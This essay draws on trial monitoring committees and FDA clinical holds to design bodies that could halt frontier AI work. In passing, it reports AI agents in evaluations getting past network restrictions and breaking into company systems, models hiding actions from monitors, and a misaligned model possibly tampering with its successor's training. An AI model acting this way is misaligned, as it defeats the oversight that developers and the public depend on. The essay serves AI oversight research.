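# Trial data monitoring committees and FDA clinical holds as models for halting frontier AI development

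## Two ways a medical trial is stopped, and why they matter for AI

A clinical trial tests a drug, device or other treatment on people. It may need to stop early because the treatment is harming them, or because it works so well that giving the other participants anything else becomes hard to defend. Two ways of stopping a trial early have long records. A data monitoring committee (DMC), a group of outside experts, reviews the results as they come in and can recommend that the trial stop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, can order a stop, called a clinical hold. Both are possible models for an AI halting body, meaning a committee or agency that can stop, or recommend stopping, work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

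### The parts of a trial

In a randomized trial, participants are assigned at random to get the new treatment or to join a control group, which gets the standard treatment or a placebo (an inert look-alike). If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in age, severity of illness and other respects, so a later difference between them suggests an effect of the treatment. Many trials are also blinded, meaning that neither the participants nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. This keeps expectations from influencing what patients report and how doctors treat them.

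Blinding has a second sense that matters more here. People are blinded in this sense if they have not seen the interim comparative data, which are the totals for each treatment group across all hospitals while the trial is still running. A doctor in an unblinded trial knows what each of her own patients takes, but she is normally still blinded in this second sense because she doesn't see those totals.

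The sponsor is the company, agency or person that runs the trial and is responsible for it, most often the drug's manufacturer. Before patients enrol, an ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants will be told enough to give informed consent. These boards have scientific, medical and lay members and usually belong to the hospital or university conducting the research. A large trial may have many boards, each responsible for the patients at its own site.

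A sponsor that wants to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. The filing covers the drug's chemistry, the animal tests and the plan for the human studies. The sponsor then waits 30 days while the agency looks for unreasonable risks, according to the FDA's *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983). If the FDA raises no objection, testing may begin. When the proposal was published, research could go ahead within the 30 days in about 90 percent of cases.

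Testing then moves through three phases, exposing more people as more is learned about the drug. According to the FDA, Phase 1 typically enrolled 20 to 80 people, mainly to study side effects and how the body handles the drug. Phase 2 enrolled up to several hundred, to look for a first sign that the drug works, and Phase 3 enrolled several hundred to several thousand, to weigh its benefits against its risks. Only a fifth of the new compounds tested under an IND reached a marketing application.

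### Recommending and ordering

Data monitoring committees are used mostly in large, late-stage trials that measure deaths, heart attacks or other serious outcomes. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) does not recommend one for most studies, and US regulations require one only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent. The committee's members and the statisticians who prepare its reports are generally the only people who see the interim comparative data. After each review, the committee makes a recommendation to the sponsor, usually to continue the trial as designed. It can also recommend changing the trial, pausing enrolment or stopping the trial altogether. The conference abstract *Data monitoring committees* lists the usual reasons for stopping: overwhelming benefit, sufficient evidence of harm, futility (the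 trial has little prospect of answering its question) and new information from outside the trial.

The committee can recommend stopping a trial, but in almost all cases the sponsor decides whether to accept that recommendation. The FDA "will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make".

*Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets, 2019) gives three reasons to keep interim results from the people who run a trial. Each extra look at unfinished data is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. Doctors who know which group is ahead may stop enrolling certain patients, or stop urging participants to keep taking the drug that seems worse. A sponsor that sees no effect on the outcome it named in advance, but a strong effect on another, may be tempted to swap the two.

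Early results can mislead, as happened in a US trial that began in December 1990. It compared two drugs, didanosine and zalcitabine, in 467 people with HIV whom the standard drug had not helped. By the first review, in August 1991, 39 patients on zalcitabine had got sicker or died, compared with 19 on didanosine. Taken alone, a gap that wide would occur by chance about nine times in a thousand if the drugs were equally good. Under the trial's rules, stopping that early required much stronger evidence, and the committee recommended continuing. A year later the count was 130 in each group. By September 1992 it was 157 on didanosine and 152 on zalcitabine, and more patients had died on didanosine (100 compared with 88). Doctors who had seen the first figures would have found it hard to put another patient on zalcitabine, and the trial might have ended before the later results came in.

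A clinical hold, by contrast, is an order that delays a proposed study or suspends one already running, according to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*. It can cover all the studies under an IND or only some of them. During the hold, the sponsor may not give the drug to new participants. Those already taking it are expected to stop, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The sponsor can dispute the order but may not resume until the FDA lifts it.

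Yet FDA staff usually do not see the interim comparative data. They have to rule on a sponsor's requests to change a trial midway, and knowing which group is doing better would bias their judgment, as it would the sponsor's. The FDA makes rare exceptions when it must assess a serious safety concern immediately, but even then it generally prefers to pass what it knows to the DMC. The agency can work this way because it can identify many grounds for a hold without comparing groups. Its examples include an impurity that may be hazardous, animal studies insufficient to support the proposed dose, and a plan to dose all participants at the same time with a product that may cause a sudden reaction.

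The FDA can stop a trial but usually lacks the close view of it that the DMC has, and the DMC has no power to stop it. The sponsor's reporting duty connects the two. When a DMC recommends a change because of serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must investigate whether the finding is reportable. If it concludes that the drug is associated with the harm, it must send the finding and the evidence to the FDA, which can then act. The weak point is that the finding reaches the FDA through the sponsor, which has the most to lose from it.

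### One trial, five signals

Suppose a company tests a new heart drug on 4,000 people with coronary artery disease. Half get the drug and half get a placebo, and the planners expect about 100 heart attacks in the first year. All the figures here are invented.

| What happens | Who can see it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 110 people have heart attacks: 72 on the drug, 38 on placebo | The DMC and its statistician | The DMC recommends a stop; the sponsor decides, and must consider whether to report to the FDA |
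| Three people lose almost all of one type of white blood cell, a rare and dangerous drug reaction | Their doctors, then the sponsor | The sponsor reports the cases to the FDA, which can impose a hold |
| Tests find a toxic impurity in the tablets | The sponsor, then the FDA | The FDA can impose a hold |
| One hospital enrols patients without explaining the risks | That hospital's ethics board, once it learns of it | The board acts, for that hospital only |
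| Deaths on the drug run at half the rate on placebo | The DMC and its statistician | The DMC may recommend an early end for benefit; the sponsor decides |

The most important difference is between the first two rows. A doctor who sees a patient's white cells vanish will suspect the drug, because few other things cause that. A heart attack in a heart patient doesn't raise the same suspicion, and a total of 110 is close to what everyone expected. The FDA uses nearly the same example to explain why some harms show up only when somebody compares the rates in the two groups.

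### Where the two procedures came from

Some trials had monitoring committees by the early 1960s, but the formal idea dates from 1967, when an outside advisory group delivered what became known as the Greenberg report to the National Heart Institute, a US government funder of large heart trials. According to the FDA, the group reasoned that somebody had to review the accumulating data to keep participants safe, and that people who had designed a trial or were running it might not interpret bad results objectively. *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, a review of the institute's early work, credits the report's call for periodic review with prompting research on sequential analysis, the mathematics of testing data repeatedly as they accumulate.

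For decades, DMCs were used mainly in government-funded trials. Industry adopted them later, for several reasons identified by the FDA. Companies were running more trials with death or serious illness as the outcome, and more of these were run jointly with government agencies that often required a DMC. Scientists had also grown warier of trials that ended early on a favourable result, and ethics boards wanted to know who was monitoring patients across many sites. No general law required companies to adopt DMCs, and they did so mainly because of funders, ethics boards and the need for credible results.

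The clinical hold has a more legal history. Before 1983, the FDA was already telling sponsors not to begin a trial when a filing raised concerns. That year it proposed to formalize the procedure, and *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987) codified it, effective that June. To encourage innovation, the same rule narrowed the agency's power by limiting holds on Phase 1 studies to cases of unreasonable and significant risk to participants and leaving questions of scientific design for later phases.

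Some commenters on the proposal wanted more protection for sponsors. One asked for 48 hours' notice of a hold imposed for safety reasons, and another asked that holds on other grounds wait until the sponsor had exhausted every appeal. The FDA refused both requests. It answered that a study could begin 30 days after the filing and later change direction without advance notice, so the agency needed a quick and informal way to step in. The same argument applies to any field where work may start without express permission. Regulators need to be able to stop work faster when it is easier to start.

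The FDA also considered letting sponsors take their first filings to private review boards instead of to the agency. Opponents feared that sponsors would shop around for a lenient board, and that a board would struggle to be independent of a company that funded its parent institution. In 1983 the FDA thought the scheme was probably unnecessary, but in 1987 it was still asking for comments on a pilot. AI developers that choose and pay their own outside evaluators invite the same two objections.

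### What there is to halt in AI

A drug trial is one bounded activity, with a start date, a protocol and a list of participants. Frontier AI development has no such single object. A halting body could stop at least four different things:

- A training run, the weeks or months of computation that turn data into a model. The developer can save its progress, pause and resume later, so the main costs are idle hardware and lost time.
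- Internal use, in which the developer's own staff and automated systems put a model to work, often before the public has access to it. A halt here means cutting off the company's own engineers, and perhaps the research that would produce the next model.
- Release to outside users. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it. If it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the model, other people hold copies, and an order to the company cannot recall them.
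- Agents acting on their own, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a company's software. A halt means ending the tasks under way and revoking the agents' access. Ordinary question-and-answer use of the same model could continue.

An order to "stop the model" would leave a developer unsure which of these it covered. The FDA responded to a similar complaint in 1987 by revising its rule so that the official who imposes a hold must specify at the outset which studies it applies to. The agency also treats new patients separately from existing ones, and a similar distinction applies to a model's customers. Refusing new customers is milder than cutting off a hospital that already depends on the model, and a sudden cut-off can itself cause harm.

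A halting body also needs a way to decide how much danger is too much. It could use a risk allowance, which is a preset limit on the total probability of catastrophe that AI development may create over a period. If the allowance were, for illustration, one in 10,000 for a year, each training run, release or deployment of agents would use up part of it, and the body would halt any work that took the total over the limit.

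The main question below is which features make the two medical stops credible, and which of those would carry over to AI. The strongest candidates are the DMC's access to data that the sponsor can't see, criteria written down before the results come in, and an order that binds the sponsor whether or not it agrees. Each is difficult to apply to AI. A drug company can stay blind to its own trial because outsiders can hold the results, but a developer has to look at its model constantly in order to build it. Some AI failures are like the lost white cells in that a single case is alarming, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers. Others are like the heart attacks and can be detected only through a comparison planned beforehand, such as a model misleading its users slightly more often than its predecessor did. Trial participants have also agreed to the risk and number in the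 thousands at most, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never agreed to it.

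## Appointing a committee the sponsor does not control

A DMC protects patients only if its members are willing to recommend a stop that the sponsor doesn't want. But the FDA admits in its 2006 guidance that these committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor", which generally selects the members, gives them their instructions and pays their fees and expenses. The agency treats independence as a matter of degree. It is greatest when members have no part in designing or running the trial and no important tie to the sponsor apart from their committee fee.

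The FDA published a draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in February 2024 and describes it as neither final nor in effect. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the new drug guidance for January to 20 October 2026, so the 2006 text remains current. Both documents are advice, and a sponsor may choose another approach if it satisfies the law.

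### Size and expertise

A committee may have as few as three members. Sponsors prefer small committees because they are easier to convene, but the FDA suggests some overlap in skills for long trials, where members may leave, and for trials that need frequent meetings. Most members are doctors who specialize in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician who knows how to analyse data repeatedly as they accumulate. The committee for an unusually risky trial may also include a medical ethicist. The FDA also sees value in a lay member who can bring the patients' perspective, such as someone with the disease or a close relative of a patient. The lay member generally shouldn't be a participant in the trial, because knowing the early results could affect whether they keep to the treatment.

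The FDA wants at least some members to have served on a DMC before, and considers this particularly important for the statistician if the committee has only one. A lone specialist's mistakes may go unnoticed because no colleague can check the work. An AI halting body with a single machine-learning expert would have the same weakness, and the developer's own staff, who know the model best, could easily persuade the other members.

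Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024) compared the two documents in *How to Run DMC?* and found that the draft drops the advice on the number of members, the types of scientist, patient representatives, and the representation of gender and ethnic groups. But under the draft, sponsors should consider whether the committee needs someone who understands informatics and technology.

### Conflicts of interest

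The most obvious conflict of interest is financial. The FDA advises sponsors to exclude anyone with a serious financial interest in the trial's outcome, and says members should generally have no continuing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor beyond their fee. The draft would extend this to the sponsor's direct competitors. A consultant to a rival might profit if the trial stopped, which is as much a reason for distrust as profiting if it continued.

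Doctors who enrol patients in the trial have a different conflict, because seeing the early results could influence how they run it. The FDA recommends leaving them off the committee. It also warns of "intellectual" conflicts, meaning strong views on the merits of the treatments under study. In 2006 it said people known for such views "may therefore not be optimal DMC members". The draft guidance is firmer and describes them as usually not appropriate.

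The researchers who know most about a disease have probably worked at some point with a company that makes drugs for it, and the FDA cautions that defining independence too narrowly could exclude them. Under the FDA's approach, the sponsor assesses each candidate, leaves out those with serious conflicts and discloses any lesser conflicts to the whole committee. It also discloses whether a member sits on another DMC for the same, a related or a competing product.

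The pool of experts is smaller still in frontier AI. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?*, a proposal for supervising AI developers, that the people able to do this work have often worked for a developer, or will. They suggest fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervising team and the developer. Even after a waiting period, a former employee who still owned shares in the company would fail the ordinary financial test until they sold them.

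The medical rule on intellectual conflicts concerns only views on the treatments in the trial. A cardiologist who believes that doctors treat heart disease badly may still serve, while one who has campaigned for the drug under test probably shouldn't. By the same reasoning, someone who has already called for a particular model to be released or withdrawn should not judge it, but a general opinion about AI risk need not disqualify anyone. A broader ban would exclude much of the AI field, because so many researchers have taken a public position on how dangerous the technology is.

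### The chair, pay and lawsuits

The sponsor often appoints the chair as well, sometimes after consulting the trial's investigators or its steering committee, which runs the trial on the sponsor's behalf. According to the FDA, experience on earlier DMCs matters most for the chair, because the other members look to the chair for leadership. The draft adds familiarity with the agency's requirements as a consideration. Sponsors typically want a chair who can build consensus and will commit to the whole trial. Consensus is useful but carries a risk in a committee meant to detect problems, because a lone member with a well-founded concern may give way. An AI oversight committee could let its members elect the chair and require the record to include any dissent.

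A single fee gives a sponsor little influence over a committee member who earns a living at a university or hospital, but that influence grows with the number of appointments. Suppose a professor with a salary of $200,000 receives $10,000 for serving on one committee, which she can afford to lose. If she instead earns $100,000 from serving on ten committees for the same company, an unwelcome recommendation on one of them could cost her far more than $10,000. A conflict check should therefore cover a member's total income from the sponsor. The FDA's advice on disclosing other committee work would not catch all of this income, because the ten drugs might be unrelated.

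Members also need protection from lawsuits. Investors might sue over a stop that wiped out a product's value, and injured people might sue because the stop came too late. The usual protection is an indemnity, a promise to cover a person's legal costs and any damages. A sponsor that makes this promise should not be able to withdraw it after a recommendation it dislikes. For an AI body, an insurance policy paid for in advance would be safer than a promise from the developer, since a stop could threaten the developer's finances. The indemnity should not cover bribery or deliberate concealment.

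### The charter and the power to dismiss

A charter sets the committee's procedures before any member knows how the results are trending. Either the sponsor or the committee may draft it, and the other then agrees to it. Under the 2006 guidance, the charter normally covers the meeting schedule, the format of the data the committee receives, who may see the data, who may attend each session, and how the sponsor will check candidates for conflicts of interest. The FDA may ask to read the charter well before the first interim analysis, ideally before the trial begins.

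The FDA says charters have grown longer and more detailed since 2006. The draft would go further by recommending minimum contents, including the reasons for choosing the members, who may vote, and how many members, from which disciplines, make up a quorum. Every member would have to agree to the charter, on record, before any interim analysis. The charter should also bar the committee from helping to redesign the trial once it has seen unblinded data.

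The draft's most important addition is that the charter would explain how members may be added or removed, how the committee may be disbanded, and how the FDA will learn of such a change and the reasons for it. The usual charter topics that the FDA listed in 2006 do not include the removal of members. Under the draft, a sponsor that wanted to get rid of a troublesome committee would have to explain why to the FDA. The draft does not specify who may remove members or on what grounds, so a charter could still give the sponsor that power.

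### What restrains a sponsor that pays the committee

Sponsors may not do what guidance recommends. In many trials the main statistician also prepared the committee's confidential reports, so the separation between sponsor and committee was incomplete. The FDA judged in 2006 that this arrangement had mostly worked well, though this was an overall impression not based on a count of trials.

The draft also sets a clearer standard for independence. It no longer describes independence as a matter of degree, drops the admission about sponsors, and calls independence "established" when members have no role in the trial and no significant ties. But it would not change anyone's incentives, because the sponsor or a steering committee would still generally appoint the members, and the sponsor would still pay them.

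Reputation is one restraint on DMC members, who are usually specialists with careers outside the sponsor. A member who overlooked a clear excess of deaths would have to face colleagues once the results came out. This restraint works best when a committee's conduct eventually becomes known, because a member whose work stays secret risks little by going along with the sponsor.

The sponsor has its own reasons to leave the committee alone. Under its regulations, the FDA expects the sponsor of a trial meant to support approval to take steps against bias. If a company pressures its committee or looks at the interim comparison, the agency may be unable to interpret the result, and the company could lose the value of years of work. An independent committee also lets the sponsor change the trial in response to outside news, such as another study's results, without suspicion that it is reacting to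 its own data. It may also help the company avoid problems with securities law, because managers who haven't seen the results can't trade on them.

The FDA can also review the committee's conduct after the trial. It recommends that the committee keep minutes of every meeting, including a confidential part explaining its recommendations. The agency may then ask for these records and the data behind each interim analysis, from which an inspector could work out what the members knew on a given date and what they did about it. This comes too late for the patients in that trial, but it gives members and sponsors a reason to behave well during the trial.

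The independence of a trial's monitoring committee depends largely on the sponsor needing the FDA's approval later. A drug company accepts an independent committee partly because it wants results the agency will believe. An AI developer has the same motive only if someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, must accept the committee's work before the developer can sell the model. Otherwise, the developer can ignore or replace its committee with little consequence.

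### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board in May 2024. The committee oversees major model releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved, according to a statement OpenAI (2025) prepared for an AI summit in Paris. A separate internal group assesses risks and advises the company's leadership.

Zico Kolter, who directs the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the four-member committee. When OpenAI gave the committee its independent status, The Decoder listed the other members as Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, retired US general Paul Nakasone and former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left the committee in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the three members other than Kolter also sat on OpenAI's board.

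By medical standards this committee is part of the sponsor. The FDA recommends that DMC members have no other role in the trial, whereas a company director helps govern the whole company. Altman's departure removed the clearest conflict, and the members' outside careers give them some freedom. But directors who must also consider revenue, competitors and fundraising are poorly placed to judge whether a profitable release should wait. The committee also has limited expertise in machine-learning research, since Kolter's is the only one of the four listed positions in that field.

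Two state attorneys general reduced these conflicts in October 2025. OpenAI was restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of its nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign group that had followed the plan closely. Several of them affect the committee:

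- The chair must stay off the for-profit company's board. Delaware's terms, as published in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, give the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, the committee's chair among them, who don't serve on the for-profit board.
- The chair keeps his access to information. Kolter may attend all meetings of the for-profit board as an observer and see what it receives about safety decisions, SecurityWeek reported, citing California's agreement.
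- Money may not count in safety decisions. Directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders, as Not For Private Gain (2026) explains.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

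The arrangement for the chair resembles the FDA's compromise between independence and knowledge, since Kolter can hear the company's reasoning without sharing responsibility for its profits. The rule about money is weaker than its medical counterpart. A DMC excludes people with a financial interest, which an outsider can check. The OpenAI rule lets directors stay on the for-profit board and specifies what they should consider, but it is hard to tell whether a director who votes to release a model has ignored the share price.

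OpenAI and Fortune describe the committee as having the authority to delay or halt releases, while Kolter said it could "request delays" until the company had taken certain precautions. The committee would be stronger than a DMC, which in almost all cases only advises, if it could order a delay, but in much the same position if it could only request one. Both descriptions concern releases, and some of the danger comes earlier, when delaying a release would not prevent it. For example, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

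The public record doesn't show whether the committee has ever used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether it had held back or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns raised by its researchers. The company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against unauthorized behaviour. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems and does not mention the committee. The delay shows that the company can hold back a model, but it can't be counted as a stop by the committee.

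A DMC also works in private, but once the trial ends, its confidential minutes can circulate and the FDA can ask for them. Model development has no such end point, so an AI committee needs a fixed date for disclosure. It could, for example, publish how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and changed during the previous year, which would reveal no technical secrets.

### A pooled fund and protection from dismissal

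Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each frontier developer have a supervising team from outside the company, with authority to halt a short, published list of actions. The team would have the access of an embedded evaluator and funding from an independent source. They borrow their test of independence from NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts. The supervising team could start under a contract with the developer, though they expect that only legislation would make it last.

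Participating developers would pay into a shared fund administered by an independent body, so that no developer paid its own supervisors directly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both collapsed. A shared fund would weaken this kind of financial dependence, since a developer that disliked a decision could not simply cut its supervisors' pay. The developer could still leave the scheme, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract binds least when stopping would mean losing years of work.

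They also sketch an independent body, which does not yet exist, to judge developers' public accounts of who can stop their work. It would have five to seven members, including people from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. The members would elect their own chair and serve fixed three-year terms. No developer or investment fund under review could have a seat, and funders could not see a judgement early unless it was about them. The body would publish its funding, decisions and mistakes each year, and would dissolve after two years if no developer or fund took part.

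The paper offers examples from banking, aviation and other fields as illustrations, and acknowledges that they don't prove the design would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends. Independent members with secure pay may still hesitate to act. In one of the paper's examples, Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

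### Who can remove the members, and who pays them?

Rosenbacke and colleagues test independence by asking who can remove the overseers and who pays them. The answers are quite different for a DMC, OpenAI's committee and the two bodies they propose.

| Body | Who can remove its members | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| DMC under the 2006 guidance | The sponsor, unless the charter provides otherwise | The sponsor |
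| OpenAI's committee | OpenAI's own governing structure, with notice to Delaware of significant governance changes | OpenAI, if they receive a fee |
| Proposed supervising team | Not the developer | A pooled fund |
| Proposed independent body | A majority of the other members | A pooled fund, with no contributor above 20 percent |

OpenAI's nonprofit has the exclusive right to appoint and remove directors of the for-profit company, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, so Altman can't dismiss a director on his own. But Delaware's terms require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the for-profit board, so most of the people with that right could also be directors of the company whose releases the committee reviews. The duty to give notice of significant changes in governance resembles the FDA's draft rule on disbanding a DMC. It would be more useful if it expressly covered replacing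 a committee member, because a company could argue that changing one person isn't significant.

The supervising team has the better pay arrangement, but it is not fully protected from dismissal. Rosenbacke and colleagues reason that the developer could not dismiss the person with the power to order a stop because that person would not report to the chief executive. But a board can remove people who don't report to the chief executive, and a developer could end the whole team's contract, a risk the researchers acknowledge. To prevent both, the contract would have to give only an outside party the power to end an appointment.

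The rules for the independent body are the most precise. Removing a member would require the votes of three of the other four members in a body of five, or four of the other six in a body of seven. No company could dismiss anyone, though a friendly majority could also protect a member who had stopped doing the job. Because no contributor may provide more than 20 percent of the budget, the body needs at least five contributors. Rosenbacke and colleagues direct their request first to five developers: the four whose leaders had responded to a call to slow down, and Microsoft. If only those five paid, each would have to give exactly a fifth, and any one of them could disrupt the budget by leaving, since the other four would then exceed the cap. The proposal also includes contributions from pension funds and other investors and requires two years of committed funding before the first judgement.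 Either would make that threat much weaker.

The proposal does not specify who would choose the first members or decide whether to reappoint them after three years. Whoever makes those choices would have influence even if they could not dismiss members, because a member hoping for another term has a reason to please them. Nonrenewable terms would remove that incentive. Several institutions with no stake in the developers could each appoint one of the first members.

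## Keeping interim results confidential

A monitoring committee is useful because its members know interim results that the sponsor doesn't. Trial rules protect that advantage by controlling who sees the data at each step. A body set up to halt AI development can't simply copy these rules, because the developer sees the evidence first.

### From the hospital to the committee

The doctors who treat a trial's patients report events such as heart attacks to the trial's database. In some trials, a panel of specialists then checks whether each event meets the trial's definition, without knowing which treatment the patient received. Nobody sees how the groups compare until a statistician adds the list of who received which treatment and calculates the results for each group.

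The FDA prefers that the statistician who analyzes interim results for the committee come from outside the sponsor and have no part in running the trial. Suppose the trial's managers are discussing whether to count strokes as well as heart attacks, and their statistician knows that strokes are much rarer on the drug. Even if she says nothing, her expression may reveal what she knows. An outside statistician avoids this problem but knows the trial less well, so the FDA wants the outsider to have enough time and data to run extra analyses for the committee. The FDA also acknowledges that an outside contractor may feel some of the same pressure as an employee.

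The statistician's report usually has two parts. The open part covers the trial as a whole, such as how fast patients are enrolling, how many have dropped out and whether hospitals send their data on time. The closed part compares the treatment groups. Meetings also have an open and a closed session. In the open session, the committee can question the sponsor, the investigators and sometimes FDA staff, who may know about practical problems that the figures don't show. The visitors then leave, and the members discuss the comparison with the statistician in the closed session. If a sponsor insists on sending someone to the closed session despite the risks, the FDA recommends that members have the option of meeting alone afterwards.

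| Information | Doctors in the trial | Sponsor | DMC and its statistician |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient's illness and side effects | Their own patients only | Yes | When a case needs review |
| Enrolment, dropouts and data quality | If the sponsor passes them on | Yes | Yes |
| Results for each treatment group | No | No | Yes |
| Minutes of the closed session | No | Not until the trial ends | Yes |

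Even totals combined across the trial's groups can hint at whether a drug works. Suppose the planners expected 100 heart attacks in a year if the drug had no effect, and only 70 occur. The sponsor might guess that the drug works, although the patients might just have been healthier than expected. The FDA therefore suggests sharing combined safety and effectiveness figures only with people who need them to do their jobs.

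The committee also splits its minutes into an open and a closed part. After each meeting the sponsor gets a short written report, which may be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. If the committee recommends a change, it should give the sponsor only as much data as the decision requires, because the trial may still continue and anything the sponsor has learned could bias the rest of it.

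### Why the committee should know which group got the drug

Printed reports often label the groups A and B so that a lost copy doesn't reveal which treatment is doing better. The statistician sends members the key separately. Some experts have argued that members should never receive the key because they might judge the data more objectively without it, but the FDA disagrees.

The first concerns side effects. If a drug is known to cause dry mouth, a table showing far more cases in group A would reveal that group A received the drug. To prevent that, the statistician would have to label the groups differently for side effects and benefits, and the committee could no longer tell whether the group with fewer deaths was also the group with more liver damage. The committee would then be unable to weigh benefits against risks, which is its most important job.

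The other reason is that the committee needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Suppose 30 people have died in group A and 18 in group B. If group A is taking the new drug, the committee may want to stop the trial. If group A is taking the placebo, the same figures suggest the drug saves lives, and the committee would probably wait for stronger evidence. Members who don't know which group is taking the drug can't choose between these responses.

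An AI halting body would face a similar imbalance. Its members would need to know which of two models is new and which is already in use, because a higher rate of deception in the new model is a reason to delay it, while the same finding in an older model that customers depend on might call for a gradual replacement.

### Why the sponsor stays blind

Early results are unstable, as the trial of two HIV drugs showed, and doctors who know the results may run the trial differently. The FDA is particularly concerned about bias that nobody can measure. If a sponsor changes the trial's main outcome after seeing the interim comparison, perhaps for a good reason, no later analysis can establish how much the early figures influenced the decision. A sponsor that hasn't seen the comparison can make the same change without casting doubt on the result.

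Companies may still want an early look at the results to decide whether to build a factory or start planning the next trial. The FDA discourages such looks but describes ways to reduce the damage. The sponsor can put its questions in writing, preferably yes-or-no ones, share the answers only with named employees, and keep those employees out of the trial's management. In some trials of very toxic treatments, the sponsor may have to follow the comparative safety data continuously to protect patients, and it should then state this in the trial's protocol in advance.

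Early results can also move a company's share price, which gives its managers a motive to publish good news.

### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested whether Contrave, an obesity drug that combines naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart. Its sponsor, Orexigen, enrolled about 8,900 overweight or obese people at raised risk of heart disease and gave half of them a placebo. The trial was due to continue until 378 participants had suffered a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease.

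The plan included an early analysis after a quarter of those events, meant only to show that Contrave did not double the risk. The FDA required this before it would consider approval. The drug passed, and the FDA approved it in September 2014 while the trial continued. The full trial had the stricter aim of ruling out a 40 percent increase.

The early figures suggested a benefit as well as safety, with 35 events on Contrave and 59 on placebo, a reduction of about 41 percent. Orexigen used them in a patent application claiming that the drug protected the heart. When the patent was issued in March 2015, while patients were still taking part in the trial, the company disclosed the result in a securities filing, and its share price jumped.

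By the next interim analysis, after about half the planned events, there had been 102 events on placebo and 90 on Contrave. The apparent reduction had shrunk to 12 percent, small enough to be due to chance. Between the two analyses, there were 43 events on placebo and 55 on Contrave, so the drug group did worse in the newer data.

| Stage of the trial | Events on placebo | Events on Contrave |
|---|---|---|
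| First look | 59 | 35 |
| Between the two looks | 43 | 55 |
| Total at the second look | 102 | 90 |

The trial's academic leaders recommended ending it, and it stopped in May 2015 after thousands of people had taken part. Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the steering committee, and his colleagues published the results in the medical journal JAMA in 2016, concluding that the drug's effect on the heart remained uncertain and that only a new trial could settle the question.

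Orexigen's first figures were accurate, and some of its staff needed to see them to prepare the application for approval. But most of the company needed to know only whether the drug had passed the test, and a yes or no would have been enough for that without producing a headline about a 41 percent reduction.

### An AI developer cannot be blinded

A drug company can go without seeing interim results because it finishes making the drug before the trial begins, and outsiders can then count the outcomes. An AI developer tests its model while still building it, and its engineers change the training in response to the failures they find. They couldn't fix those problems without seeing the results.

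Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers or work against them, argues that this is too late because some of the most severe risks arise while the developer is using the model internally. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with the training of its successor.

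A trial's data monitoring committee holds evidence that the sponsor lacks, and confidentiality protects the trial from the sponsor's influence. An outside AI evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show it, so confidentiality mostly protects the developer from public scrutiny. If a body with the power to halt AI development adopted the committee's confidentiality rules without accounting for this difference, it would withhold evidence from the public while the developer saw everything.

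Some things are still worth keeping from the developer, most importantly test questions. If a developer knows the questions, it may train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. An evaluator can write its own secret tests, but it usually has to run them on the developer's computers, which may record every question.

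The FDA's advice about yes-or-no answers is useful here. Suppose an evaluator has 400 secret tasks and the model fails 40 of them, mostly by hiding its actions from a monitoring system. The evaluator could report the type of failure and give the engineers ten examples to study. It would then retire those ten tasks and use the other 390 to check whether the fix worked on cases the engineers hadn't seen. This protects the remaining tasks only if the developer also agrees not to search its own records for them.

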